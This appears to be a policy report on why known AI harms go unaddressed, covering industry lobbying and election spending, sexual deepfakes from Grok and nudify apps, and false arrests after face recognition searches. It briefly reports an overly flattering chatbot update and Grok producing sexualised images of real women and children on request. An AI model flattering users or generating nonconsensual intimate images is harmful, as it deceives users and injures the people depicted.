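| Meta | July–September | $5.9 million | not given | Gold |
| Anthropic | January–June | $3.53 million | nearly tripled | Digi.no |
| OpenAI | January–June | $2.22 million | nearly doubled | Digi.no |
| Google | January–June | about $6.5 million | little change | Digi.no |
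| Microsoft | January–June | about $5 million | little change | Digi.no |

These totals cover everything the companies lobby about, including government contracts, so they overstate spending on safety rules. They are also small for such companies. The three firms in the first row have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024. That is less than 0.1% of the $41 billion that the American AI market earned in 2025 alone, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

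Much more money went into the 2026 US congressional elections, mostly through super PACs, which are political committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates. Campaign Legal Center, which wants stricter limits on political money, reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and related groups. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats.

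The largest network, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife were among the other biggest donors. The network wants light regulation and a single set of national AI rules that would override state laws (known as preemption).

At its launch, the network said it would oppose policies that "stifle innovation" or help China to lead in AI, and its leaders warned of a "patchwork of regulation" that would slow AI down and cause American workers to lose jobs (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI's president and Andreessen Horowitz*). The network has also said it wants safety rules, as long as they are national. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC endorses three Dems* (2026) quotes one of the network's leaders, Josh Vlasto, calling for a federal framework that would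 create jobs, beat China and protect children and other users.

The complaint about a patchwork has some merit, because complying with many different state laws is expensive and does not always make anyone safer. But if a federal law overrides the state laws before Congress has agreed on a replacement, companies may have no binding rules. In 2025 both OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz supported a ten-year ban on new state AI laws. The House passed it as part of a larger bill, but it failed in the Senate after members of both parties opposed it.

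Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a shorter version proposed the next year by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. A safety group complained that the proposal did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By late November 2026, tech companies had lost fights over preemption in the Senate and in Connecticut, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Meanwhile, California and New York passed laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents.

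The industry did no better in elections. In June 2026 Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million in New York to defeat Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's AI safety law, in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First, a rival network that favours stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, spent about $15 million to support him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. The industry's largest spending on a competitive general election race was $4.8 million for a Republican in South Carolina, who lost in November.

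By then the networks had become cautious. A week before the election, Sledge (2026) found in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories.

Win rates are a poor measure of influence, because a committee can raise its rate by backing candidates who were going to win anyway. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows this pattern in the record of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future took as its model. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. White argues that such groups get much of their power in Congress from politicians' fear of them. If so, their money could delay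 a law even if it never changed an election result.

Olson's argument fits the source of the money better than it fits the outcome. Much of the money on both sides came from a few donors with a great deal at stake. Public First, which favours regulation, outspent its rival in the Bores race, so a campaigner for stricter rules quoted by POGO is wrong to say that all the money is on the side of no regulation. But Public First also depends heavily on an AI company. On general election day, voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. That also fits Olson's argument, because people who live near a proposed data centre have far more to lose than a typical chatbot user.

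Reported spending on lobbying has risen similarly in Europe. Agence Europe's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025) cites a count by two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which found that the digital industry's spending in Brussels rose from €113 million in 2023 to €151 million in 2025. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package to delay parts of the EU's AI Act and weaken data protection rules. The two groups' *How Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back of digital rights* (2026) argues that the package closely follows the companies' demands. This is consistent with successful lobbying but does not prove it, since the Commission could have had its own reasons for wanting fewer rules.

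### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Elected officials have their own reasons to wait. The best-known evidence comes from natural disasters, which are useful to study because governments do not choose when they happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined election returns, federal spending and disaster damage for American counties over the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. It separated spending on relief, such as payments to farmers who had lost crops, from spending on preparedness, such as flood control, and totaled each over the three years before an election.

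They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party, adjusting for disaster damage and the party's previous result in the county. They also included fixed effects for each county and each election, which remove lasting differences between counties and national swings between elections. In effect, they tested whether a county supported the president's party more than usual when it had received more money than usual.

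Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief. Raising relief from $1 to $10 per person increased the party's vote share by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000. Spending on preparedness had no significant effect on the vote. Between 1985 and 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, nearly 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

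The neglected spending was worth a lot. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% increase in preparedness spending over two four-year election cycles reduced damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, so the increase prevented about $49.4 million of it. Preparedness spending over two cycles averaged $670 million, so a 1% increase cost about $6.7 million. The return on each dollar was therefore

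$49.4 million ÷ $6.7 million ≈ $7.37

in a single cycle. Counting later cycles as well, with a 4% interest rate and projects that lose 6% of their value each year, they put the total at about $15. This is an average return. If the government had already paid for the most urgent projects, the next one would save less.

The study offers only limited support for the usual explanation, that voters are short-sighted. Voters ignored preparedness projects even when the government started and finished them within one presidential term, and they did not respond to the largest projects either. The clearest pattern was in relief spending, where voters rewarded payments made directly to individuals but showed no significant response to collective relief, such as clearing debris. So they may have been rewarding money they personally received more than relief in general.

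This makes the result more discouraging for AI safety. A rule that prevents false arrests or invented legal citations protects people in general without sending anyone a payment. The comparison is indirect, though, because such a rule may need very little federal spending. Some later research is more encouraging. The 2035 Initiative's policy brief *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* argues that legislators underestimate the public's interest in preparation. Both findings could be right, because people may care about preparation without voting on it. In that case, a politician who campaigned on prevention might win votes that the older data would not predict.

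### How organisations get used to warning signs

The firms and officials described so far understood the risk and calculated that acting would gain them little. Organisations can also stop seeing warning signs as warnings because earlier ones did no harm. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. She developed the idea in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the American space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven.

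Rubber seals called O-rings were supposed to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. On several earlier flights, gas had reached the seals and damaged them. The design did not allow for this, but the shuttles returned safely. After each inspection, engineers and managers found reasons to treat the damage as an acceptable risk, and that judgment became the standard for the next decision. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters argued against flying in such cold weather, because cold made the rubber less able to seal. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and the company's managers then overruled the engineers.

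The safe flights proved less than they seemed to. Challenger's last launch was the shuttle programme's 25th. If every launch had a 4% chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe ones in a row would still be

0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.375.

A very dangerous vehicle could well have had a record that good. NASA's managers were making a decision from experience and, like the students in Haifa, had too small a sample.

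Vaughan found that managers had mostly followed the organisation's own procedures, and she rejected the view that they had knowingly risked the crew's lives to keep to a schedule. If she is right, fines and lawsuits would not have been enough to prevent the disaster, because people do not weigh a risk they have stopped seeing. Incentives still matter in her account, since pressure to launch on time helped shape what counted as acceptable, but they work slowly and the people involved may not notice their effect.

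Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) apply this and other research on disasters to AI in *Unsafe at any AUC*. AUC, or area under the curve, is a common measure of how accurately a model sorts cases. They argue that many disasters that look like freak accidents came from known hazards. They also argue that safety is a property of the whole system, including its staff, deadlines and procedures, so a model's good benchmark score does not show that the system using it is safe.

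One mistake Kroll and colleagues describe is calculating the risk of a disaster by multiplying the small chances that each part will fail. Suppose a chatbot has three safeguards, each of which fails once in 100 cases. If the failures are independent, all three fail together once in a million cases. But if there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that a single faulty update disables all three, the true risk is about a thousand times higher than the calculated risk.

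Another of their examples is a model built to choose which patients should get extra care. Its developers used past spending as a measure of how ill people were. Less had been spent on Black patients in the United States than on white patients with the same conditions, so the model underestimated Black patients' needs. The developers had been worried about bias, but they did not see that their measure of illness had introduced it.

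According to Kroll and colleagues, business pressure led Boeing to suppress safety work on a new subsystem in its 737 MAX-8 airliner. Boeing told regulators that the subsystem had performed well in a military tanker, but the airliner's version differed in important ways. The company did not tell pilots about the differences, and fatal crashes followed. Kroll and colleagues also warn that safety checks can become a ritual that staff perform because the procedure requires it, not because it reduces risk. Their suggestions include senior safety staff, serious reviews after near misses and rewards for employees who habitually look for problems.

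These suggestions are plausible, but a collection of disasters cannot show how well they work. Many companies probably rush their work and discourage bad news without ever causing a disaster, and nobody investigates them as closely as the ones that do. So the examples show how people can miss a known hazard, but not how often they do. AI companies may also differ from NASA, because some of them release products to millions of users within weeks and get far more feedback than NASA could from 24 flights. But feedback only helps if the company acts on it. In 2025 OpenAI launched an overly flattering chatbot update even though some of its testers had said something felt off.

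### Which risks get researchers' attention

Companies and universities also have to choose which risks to study. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) examined these choices by searching for keywords in the technical documentation for seven families of AI models from 2022 to 2025, including OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. It also searched the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences.

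Companies had covered discrimination and hate speech from the start. They also paid considerable attention to false information, harmful content and malicious use, but said much less about damage to users' thinking and mental health. The imbalance was even greater in the conference papers. Of about 18,000 papers in 2025, more than 2,000 dealt with AI safety, but only 10 with cognitive and mental health. The search found two papers on addiction to AI and none on deskilling, the loss of abilities that people stop practising.

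Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons for the imbalance:

- Companies work first on harms that the law already covers.
- They prefer safety work that makes a product more trusted and pleasant to use, which helps it to sell.
- Violent or sexual content is easy to recognise in a single answer, while dependence develops over many conversations.
- Researchers choose problems on which they can make progress and publish quickly.
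- Universities follow the industry's agenda, because companies have most of the money, computing power and talent.

They say the list is incomplete and "heavily based on our perception". Their counts show where attention went but not why. The keyword search may also have missed relevant work that used other terms, such as papers on chatbots that flatter their users.

The first reason on the list is worth testing because it could keep a harm neglected for years. If companies mainly study harms that the law covers, they will produce little evidence about other harms, and legislators who are waiting for evidence will have less reason to pass a law. The second reason resembles the externality problem. A company that encouraged its customers to use a chatbot less might protect some of them, but it would probably lose business. Neither reason explains why false information remains common, even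 though researchers have given it more attention than almost any other AI harm.

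## Sexual deepfakes

*The State of Deepfakes* (Ajder, Patrini and colleagues, 2019) traces the practice to November 2, 2017, when a Reddit user named "deepfakes" opened a forum for putting the faces of famous women into pornographic videos. That December, the journalist Samantha Cole described the videos in the online magazine *Motherboard* and warned that faking a sex video of anybody would soon be trivially easy. Reddit closed the forum on February 7, 2018. By then the software was public, and somebody registered the first website devoted to deepfake pornography that month.

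Cole's warning came about five weeks after the forum opened, so strictly speaking the earliest cases were not yet a known harm, though nearly all the later ones were.

### Deeptrace's count

Ajder and his co-authors worked for Deeptrace, an Amsterdam company that sold tools for detecting deepfakes. In June and July 2019 they found 14,678 deepfake videos online, 84% more than the 7,964 the company had found the previous December. Dedicated deepfake pornography sites hosted 13,254 of them and mainstream pornography sites another 802, together 96% of the total. The four largest dedicated sites for which the team had figures showed more than 134 million views.

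The team found the dedicated sites through Google and through links on deepfake forums, then used a program to list every video on the five largest. On ten popular pornography sites, they searched for the word "deepfake". On YouTube, they counted only channels that mostly published deepfakes, because a plain search returned too many videos that only discussed them.

These methods missed videos that people shared privately or labelled differently, so the total is probably too low. The narrow search on YouTube may also have made the pornographic share too high, but not by enough to change the conclusion. For the true share to be 80%, the team would have had to overlook nearly 2,900 non-pornographic videos after finding only 622. A few of the videos the team counted as deepfakes may have been ordinary edits.

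The count is less reliable on who the victims were. Everyone in the pornographic videos the team analysed was a woman, and 99% worked in entertainment. But the team identified people by looking up names from the video titles in Wikidata, which covers well-known people and would rarely have had an entry for a student or an office worker. The count also left out still images, which were becoming the easier way to target someone who was not famous.

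In June 2019, an app called DeepNude showed how easy it had become to make sexual deepfakes. It produced a fake nude from a single photo in 30 seconds, while one online service of the time needed 250 photos of a woman and two days to make a video. DeepNude worked only on women. After Cole wrote about the app, so many people tried to download it that its servers failed. The creators withdrew it, saying that the world was not ready, and three weeks later put it up for sale at $30,000. An anonymous buyer bought it, but other people were already distributing copies.

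Ajder told the BBC that year that the debate was all about politics and fraud, and that people were forgetting a form of deepfake that was already harming many women. His own team wrote three pages on pornography and six on politics and cybersecurity. In their two main political cases, from Gabon and Malaysia, people had doubted videos that were probably real, since experts found no sign of manipulation. Such doubt can be dangerous, and it may have contributed to an attempted coup in Gabon, but in 2019 the women in the 14,000 pornographic videos deserved more attention.

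### Early state laws and a long federal delay

Virginia acted quickly, and from July 2019 its law against sharing intimate images to harass someone also covered fake ones. California gave victims the right to sue from January 2020. In Congress, Senator Ben Sasse introduced a bill on malicious deepfakes in December 2018 and Representative Yvette Clarke another in 2019, but neither became law.

| In force | Measure | Whom it targets | Time since Cole's warning |
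|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Virginia's criminal law | People who share images to harass | 1 year 7 months |
| January 2020 | California's right to sue | People who make or share images | 2 years 1 month |
| May 2025 | Take It Down Act, criminal part | People who publish images | 7 years 5 months |
| May 2026 | Take It Down Act, removal duty | Online platforms | 8 years 5 months |
| August 2026, on hold since October | Minnesota's ban | Makers and operators of tools | 8 years 8 months |

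The first binding measure anywhere, a Virginia law, came after a delay of only 19 months, but it applied in one state and did not cover the websites and apps.

Sexual deepfakes of a celebrity and of schoolgirls changed the politics in Washington. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post drew more than 45 million views in about 17 hours. X temporarily blocked searches for her name. Within days, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue. Elliston Berry was 14 when a classmate in Texas made fake nudes of her and posted them on Snapchat. They stayed up for about nine months, until the office of Senator Ted Cruz contacted the company. Cruz and Senator Amy Klobuchar then introduced the Take It Down Act, which passed the House 409 to 2. President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025.

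### What the Take It Down Act covers

The Act makes it a federal crime to publish or threaten to publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or a realistic fake. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of children. This part of the Act took effect immediately.

Platforms had another year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, sites and apps that mainly host material from their users have had to remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty and takes complaints through a dedicated website. Its *Understanding the Take It Down Act* (2026) invited librarians to a session on the law that December.

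The Act has large gaps. A person who makes a fake nude without sharing it commits no crime under the Act, and neither does the company whose app produced the image. Victims cannot use the Act to sue anyone. It covers nudity and sexual acts, so a fake picture of a woman in a bikini usually falls outside it, however humiliating. The 48 hours begin only when someone sends a request, so the victim must first learn that the image exists, and a classmate can save a copy well before the 48 hours are up.

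Civil liberties groups such as the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected instead that the Act gives platforms a reason to delete images without checking whether the requests are valid. A platform risks a penalty if it wrongly keeps an image up but faces none for removing a lawful one, and the Act sets no punishment for false requests. This flaw is serious, but a narrow change could fix it. Congress could penalise bad-faith requests without lengthening the deadline for genuine ones.

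### The DEFIANCE Act in the House

The DEFIANCE Act would fill one of the gaps by giving victims a federal right to sue. Under the terms set out in Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a victim could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them, who asked for one and received it, or who kept one intending to share it. The victim would have to show that the defendant knew they had not consented or recklessly ignored whether they had. Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the image was connected to stalking, harassment or sexual assault, and victims would have ten years to sue.

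The Senate passed the bill in July 2024, but the House never voted on it. The Senate passed it again on January 13, 2026, and by late November the House had still not voted. CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* reports that Hilton, who says more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, went to Washington on November 17 to ask for a vote. If the House does not vote before this Congress ends, supporters will have to start again.

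Concerns about free speech do not explain the delay well. *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, an appeal by Fight for the Future, a digital rights group that campaigns against online censorship, praises the bill as specific enough to leave other speech alone. Raw Story's *Terrified GOP scuttles 'splashy' bill to stop foe* (2026) relays another outlet's report that Republican leaders were holding the bill back to avoid giving a victory to its House sponsor, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, who might run for president in 2028. Unnamed sources and a partisan outlet are weak evidence for a claim about motive. Still, the Senate has passed the bill twice, so the delay is plainly not due to a lack of evidence of harm.

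### Grok

Until the end of 2025, someone who wanted a sexual deepfake usually had to look for a special website or app. Then Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, made them available on X, one of the world's largest social networks. In late December, users found they could reply to a woman's photo and tell Grok to put her in a bikini or transparent clothing. Grok posted the result publicly, often beneath her post.

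The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. The estimate included images of people in swimwear and underwear. Campaigners have since overstated it. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, writes that Grok users sexualised 3.5 million people, but the original figure counted images, and one person can appear in many.

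The Take It Down Act did little to help. Its criminal provisions were in force, but its removal requirement would not take effect for more than four months, and many of the pictures showed too little nudity for the Act to cover them. xAI also could not claim to be unaware of the problem, because in August 2025, according to Sherman, 47 state and territorial attorneys general had written to technology and financial companies asking them to act on this kind of material.

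In January 2026 xAI restricted image generation on X to paying subscribers, then pledged to stop Grok from editing photos of real people into revealing clothes. Reuters reporters who tested Grok in mid and late January found that it still complied with most of their requests, even when they said that the person had not agreed. By April the Grok app had improved. *Dangerous by Design*, a report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, found that the iPhone and Android versions both refused to undress women in uploaded photos.

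The same researchers then tried Uncensored AI, a separate app that sent its requests to xAI. It showed a woman topless when they asked. The developer, in Tokyo, said he had "no idea" that Grok could produce such images and tightened his own settings. At least some of the protection seems to have been in xAI's own app rather than in the model it sold to other developers, so testers who checked only the Grok app would have missed the problem.

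Several lawsuits followed. *xAI sues Minnesota over the first US 'nudify' ban* (Stan, 2026) mentions a class action over sexual images of children. In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. The company has also sued users who, it says, got around Grok's safeguards. Suing users may deter some people, but it also puts the blame on customers for using a capability that xAI gave them.

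### Who makes money from undressing apps

Apple and Google both prohibit apps that undress people, and both stores have carried them. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* (2026) describes a test in October. Researchers set up four accounts for an imaginary 13-year-old boy, two with each company, and turned on parental controls for one of each pair. They searched for 14 terms, downloaded the first 15 results for each and tried the apps on AI-generated pictures of women. They found 135 apps that met their definition. According to AppMagic, which estimates app sales, they had taken in $3.9 billion worldwide from 5.5 billion downloads.

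Sherman wrongly describes this as the revenue of Apple and Google. It is the revenue of the apps, and the stores keep a commission. If the figure is what customers paid, and the stores took their usual 15% to 30%, their share was about $0.6 billion to $1.2 billion.

Even that is probably much more than they earned from undressing. In April the same group had put the lifetime revenue of the apps it found at $122 million, and in January the Tech Transparency Project had put it at $117 million. The figure rose thirtyfold in six months because the October researchers had added broad search terms such as "AI photo editor" and "AI video generator", which lead to popular apps with many innocent uses, and the total includes everything those apps earned. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) adds that some of the apps could only put people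 in bikinis or lingerie. Mantzarlis (2025), in *AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions*, estimated that the whole trade in dedicated undressing tools was worth at most $36 million a year.

Sherman gives Grok as an example of the apps behind the $3.9 billion. The Tech Transparency Project had left Grok out of its April count because the app refused the requests, so the October total may well exclude Grok's revenue too.

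Apple said it bans such apps and removes developers who add the feature after passing review, which it called "bait-and-switch". Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple added a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" to its guidelines and tightened its rule on hidden features. Google said it had suspended the offending apps and restricted related searches. However, apps that the stores had removed kept working on the test phones.

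Hidden features are a real problem for app review. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a *Wired* report from November on a network of more than 400 apps and websites. The apps looked harmless in the store and showed a deepfake tool only after installation. *400 harmless-looking apps were hiding deepfake tools* (Komando, 2026) reports that some posed as workout coaches, tutors or editors for pet photos. The network was traced to Chinese developers and a company in Hong Kong. A reviewer who spent ten minutes with such an app could reasonably have approved it.

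But other apps were open about their purpose. In April, Apple's app store ran an ad for a face-swapping app at the top of its results for "deepfake", and Google's promoted one with a template named "AI remove clothes". Both stores had also suggested search terms that led to more such apps.

Apple and Google have mostly removed apps after someone else found them. Each removed more than two dozen after the January investigation, and after the April investigation Apple removed 15 and Google seven. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent both companies cease-and-desist letters about 13 apps, according to *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action* (Tate, 2026). Apple then removed several, according to *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone* (Pal, 2026). Three senators also sent questions in November.

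Profit alone is a poor explanation for this. Apple's services business brings in more than $100 billion a year, and losing the dedicated undressing apps would barely reduce that. Thorough review costs more, because any general photo editor might be able to produce nudes and staff would have to keep testing it after each update. Until 2026 the stores also faced little penalty for skipping that work, and the harm fell on the women in the pictures.

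### Minnesota's ban and the free-speech objection

MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) calls Minnesota's law against nudification tools the first of its kind in the country. From August 1, 2026, it barred website operators, software developers and others from letting users create realistic images of an identifiable person that show an intimate body part missing from the original photo. Companies faced civil penalties of up to $500,000, and victims could sue. The state Senate passed the law unanimously and only one House member withheld support, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026).

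xAI sued on July 27, arguing that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. Judge Donovan Frank twice refused to block the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months after the governor signed it and had not shown that it would suffer irreparable harm. In Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk’s company loses fight on ‘nudification’ ban*, the judge's order describes the harm from these tools as undisputed. The US Justice Department nonetheless sided with xAI. On October 2 an appeals court put the law on hold in one sentence, without giving reasons. None of these orders settled whether the law is constitutional.

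Mike Masnick, who runs the technology site Techdirt, dislikes both Musk and undressing apps, but in *The Worst Person You Know Just Filed A Good First Amendment Lawsuit* (2026) he argues that xAI has a case because the legislature drafted the ban badly. He compares the ban with an earlier Minnesota law against sharing private sexual images, which the state's Supreme Court upheld in 2020. That law restricted protected speech, but it was narrow enough to pass strict scrutiny, which requires a law to serve a compelling interest by the least restrictive means.

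The court gave five reasons, which Techdirt quotes. The earlier law defined the images precisely, applied only to people who shared them intentionally, had seven exemptions (including journalism, medical treatment and research), required a lack of consent and covered only private speech. The 2026 ban does not depend on consent. In Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026), Masnick points out that the ban could penalise a company because someone edited a photo of themselves and liked the result. The American Civil Liberties Union of Minnesota had supported an early version of the bill but opposed the final one for failing to balance free speech against the rights of victims.

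Masnick is right about consent, but copying the earlier law would not solve the problem. That law applied to a person who shared a picture and usually knew whether the subject had agreed, whereas a toolmaker does not know. If the state had to prove that xAI intended to harm a particular woman, it would almost never succeed. If xAI could rely on users ticking a box to confirm consent, people would tick it whether or not they had consent. A better law might punish companies that market a tool for undressing people in pictures, or that know their tool does this and fail to take reasonable precautions. It could also exempt people who verifiably edit pictures of themselves. Such a law would be harder to enforce than a flat ban, but more likely to survive in court.

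### Which obstacle mattered when

In the first two years, victims of sexual deepfakes could rarely sue anyone. The law allowed them to sue the person who made a video, but they usually could not find out who it was. They usually could not sue the website either, because Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a federal law from 1996, generally prevents people from suing a website over what its users post. The actress Scarlett Johansson, one of the early targets, told the *Washington Post* in 2018 that fighting the videos was useless. Without her money and lawyers, few private citizens had a chance of fighting them successfully.

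Neither obstacle explains why Congress took until 2025. Section 230 does not block federal criminal law, so Congress could have made publishing these images a crime as soon as the first bills appeared. Speech law was not a complete barrier either, since Minnesota's Supreme Court had upheld a similar law in 2020. Meta, Google and X were among the companies that backed the Take It Down Act, so industry lobbying probably did not cause the delay, at least near the end. By 2024, the victims included Swift and teenagers whose parents could get a senator's attention. The women in the 2019 videos had suffered the same kind of harm, but Congress did not pass a law in response. Their lack of political power best explains the delay in those years, though the timing alone cannot prove it.

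The House has not passed the DEFIANCE Act, even though the victims of sexual deepfakes include famous people. Ocasio-Cortez, who would vote on the bill, has said that people have made sexual deepfakes of her too. Whoever controls the House schedule can stop a popular bill without arguing against it.

Speech law became the main obstacle to holding toolmakers liable in 2026. Section 230 may protect them less than it protects a website that hosts users' uploads, because a tool like Grok generates the image itself, but courts have yet to settle the point. Anonymity still protects many smaller developers. When the Tech Transparency Project wrote to the developers it had investigated, some messages bounced. Others were in Armenia, Pakistan and Hong Kong, where an American court order may achieve little. Apple and Google are much easier to find, and most of these developers depend on their app stores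 to reach customers. The DEFIANCE Act would not remove these obstacles, because it targets the people who make, request and share the images. It would probably help most in schools, where the victim often knows who did it.

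## False arrests after face recognition searches

A person jailed because of a face recognition search may never learn that software supplied the name. They do know who arrested them, whereas a victim of a sexual deepfake often cannot find out who made it. The remedy also looks simpler than it does for deepfakes, because a police department can decide for itself how much checking a match needs. Many departments already have a rule that a match is only a lead, yet officers keep arresting the wrong people.

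### How a search works

Police start with a *probe image*, often a still from a security camera. Software finds the face in it and converts the face into a list of numbers. It has already done the same for every face in a database, which may hold mug shots, driver's licence photos or pictures from social media. It then scores how similar the probe is to each stored face and ranks the results.

Face recognition software that controls a locked door or a border gate needs a *threshold*, a minimum score below which it reports no match. Police searches often have no threshold. Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification* describes a test mode that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses to imitate such searches. The program returns a fixed number of candidates, however weak their scores, and a person has to pick the right one, or reject them all if the culprit is not in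 the database.

Anil Jain, a computer scientist at Michigan State University, used face recognition to compare photos of the two brothers who bombed the Boston Marathon in 2013 with a million driver's licence photos. NPR's *Researchers find flaws in police facial recognition* (2016) reports that the younger brother came up among the top ten candidates, along with nine innocent people. The older brother, who was wearing dark glasses, did not come up.

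### Ten false candidates from a one-in-a-million error

Suppose that a program with a threshold wrongly matches two different people once in a million comparisons. That would be excellent for unlocking a phone. In a search of 10 million faces, though, the expected number of false candidates is

10,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 10.

This can happen even if the culprit is not in the database. Only about 1 in 22,000 searches would return no false candidates. If the culprit is in the database and the software finds him, he is one of about eleven candidates, and an officer who picked one at random would be wrong ten times out of eleven.

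With a stricter threshold that allows one false match in a billion comparisons, only about one search in 100 would produce a false candidate. But a blurry picture of the real culprit may then score below the threshold too, so a department that is most concerned about missing a culprit has a reason to set it low.

The ten are the people in the database whom the software finds most similar to the culprit, so they will often look like him to a human being too. A larger database is more likely to include the culprit, but it also supplies closer lookalikes.

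### Warnings from 2016 to 2019

On October 18, 2016, three researchers at a privacy centre at Georgetown University's law school published *The Perpetual Line-Up* (Garvie, Bedoya and Frankle, 2016), based on a year of research and more than 100 requests for police records. They found that police could search the faces of over 117 million American adults, about half the total, and that no state had a comprehensive law on the practice. Only two agencies had made their purchase of the software conditional on accuracy tests. One company advertised 95% accuracy, but its contract with a San Diego agency disclaimed liability if the product fell short.

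Garvie and colleagues thought police use of face recognition had real benefits and did not want to stop it. They asked for laws requiring reasonable suspicion before a search, court orders for most searches of licence photos, and regular audits. They also warned that the human check on the software was weaker than police and vendors suggested. In one study they cited, people without special training made the wrong decision about a match half the time.

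*Gender Shades*, by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, followed in February 2018. They ran 1,270 photos of politicians from Africa and Europe through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The worst product misjudged the gender of 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misjudged the gender of more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

These figures are error rates for guessing whether a face is male or female, though people often cite them as error rates for police searches. Gender classification was much easier for outsiders to test than identification, because the companies sold it online and a test takes only one labelled photo per person. Testing identification takes several photos of each person and a large database to search. The study showed that companies were selling products that worked far worse for some groups than for others, but it did not measure how often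 a search names the wrong person.

NIST did measure that, in tests of nearly 200 algorithms on more than 18 million photos, published in December 2019. Most of the algorithms were more accurate for some groups than for others. When they compared one photo with another, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for some groups. On American mug shots, the rates were highest for Native Americans and also elevated for Black and Asian people. Several algorithms from China did not have this problem with East Asian faces, which suggests that training data matter. In searches of a mug shot database, Black women had the most false matches, though some of the most accurate algorithms showed little difference between groups. If a tenfold higher rate applied to every comparison in the example above, the search would return 100 false candidates instead of ten.

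In February 2019, police in New Jersey arrested Nijeer Parks, an innocent man, after a false face recognition match. He spent ten days in jail. His arrest is the earliest known case of this kind, and it came more than two years after the Georgetown warning.

### Accuracy today

The software has improved a great deal. In 2018 NIST found that the best algorithm missed fewer than 0.2% of the people it should have found in a database of 12 million, if the photos were good portraits. But for at least 10% of images, the scores were so weak that a true match looked no different from a false one. NIST (2019) put that share at 5% or more.

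According to ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024), an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of people in the 2024 round, at a setting where one search in 1,000 gave a false alarm. With a database of 12 million faces, that would be one false match in about 12 billion comparisons, so the one-in-a-million rate is much too pessimistic for the best software and good photos. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French-owned vendor, came first in most of NIST's latest tests and reports that its errors on visa and border photos have fallen by more than 40% since its 2025 entry.

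These figures are a weaker guide to police work than vendors imply. Pictures from a security camera near a ceiling are worse than mug shots or visa photos. The false alarm rate also applies only when the system uses a similarity threshold. Without one, a search for someone who is not in the database always returns a full list of innocent people, no matter how good the algorithm is.

### Robert Williams

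In October 2018 a man stole five watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. The city's police sent a dim still from the security video to the Michigan State Police, whose search returned an old driver's licence photo of Robert Williams, a Black man living in a suburb. A detective put that photo in a set of six and showed the set to a security contractor for the shop. The contractor, who had seen only the video and not the theft itself, picked Williams.

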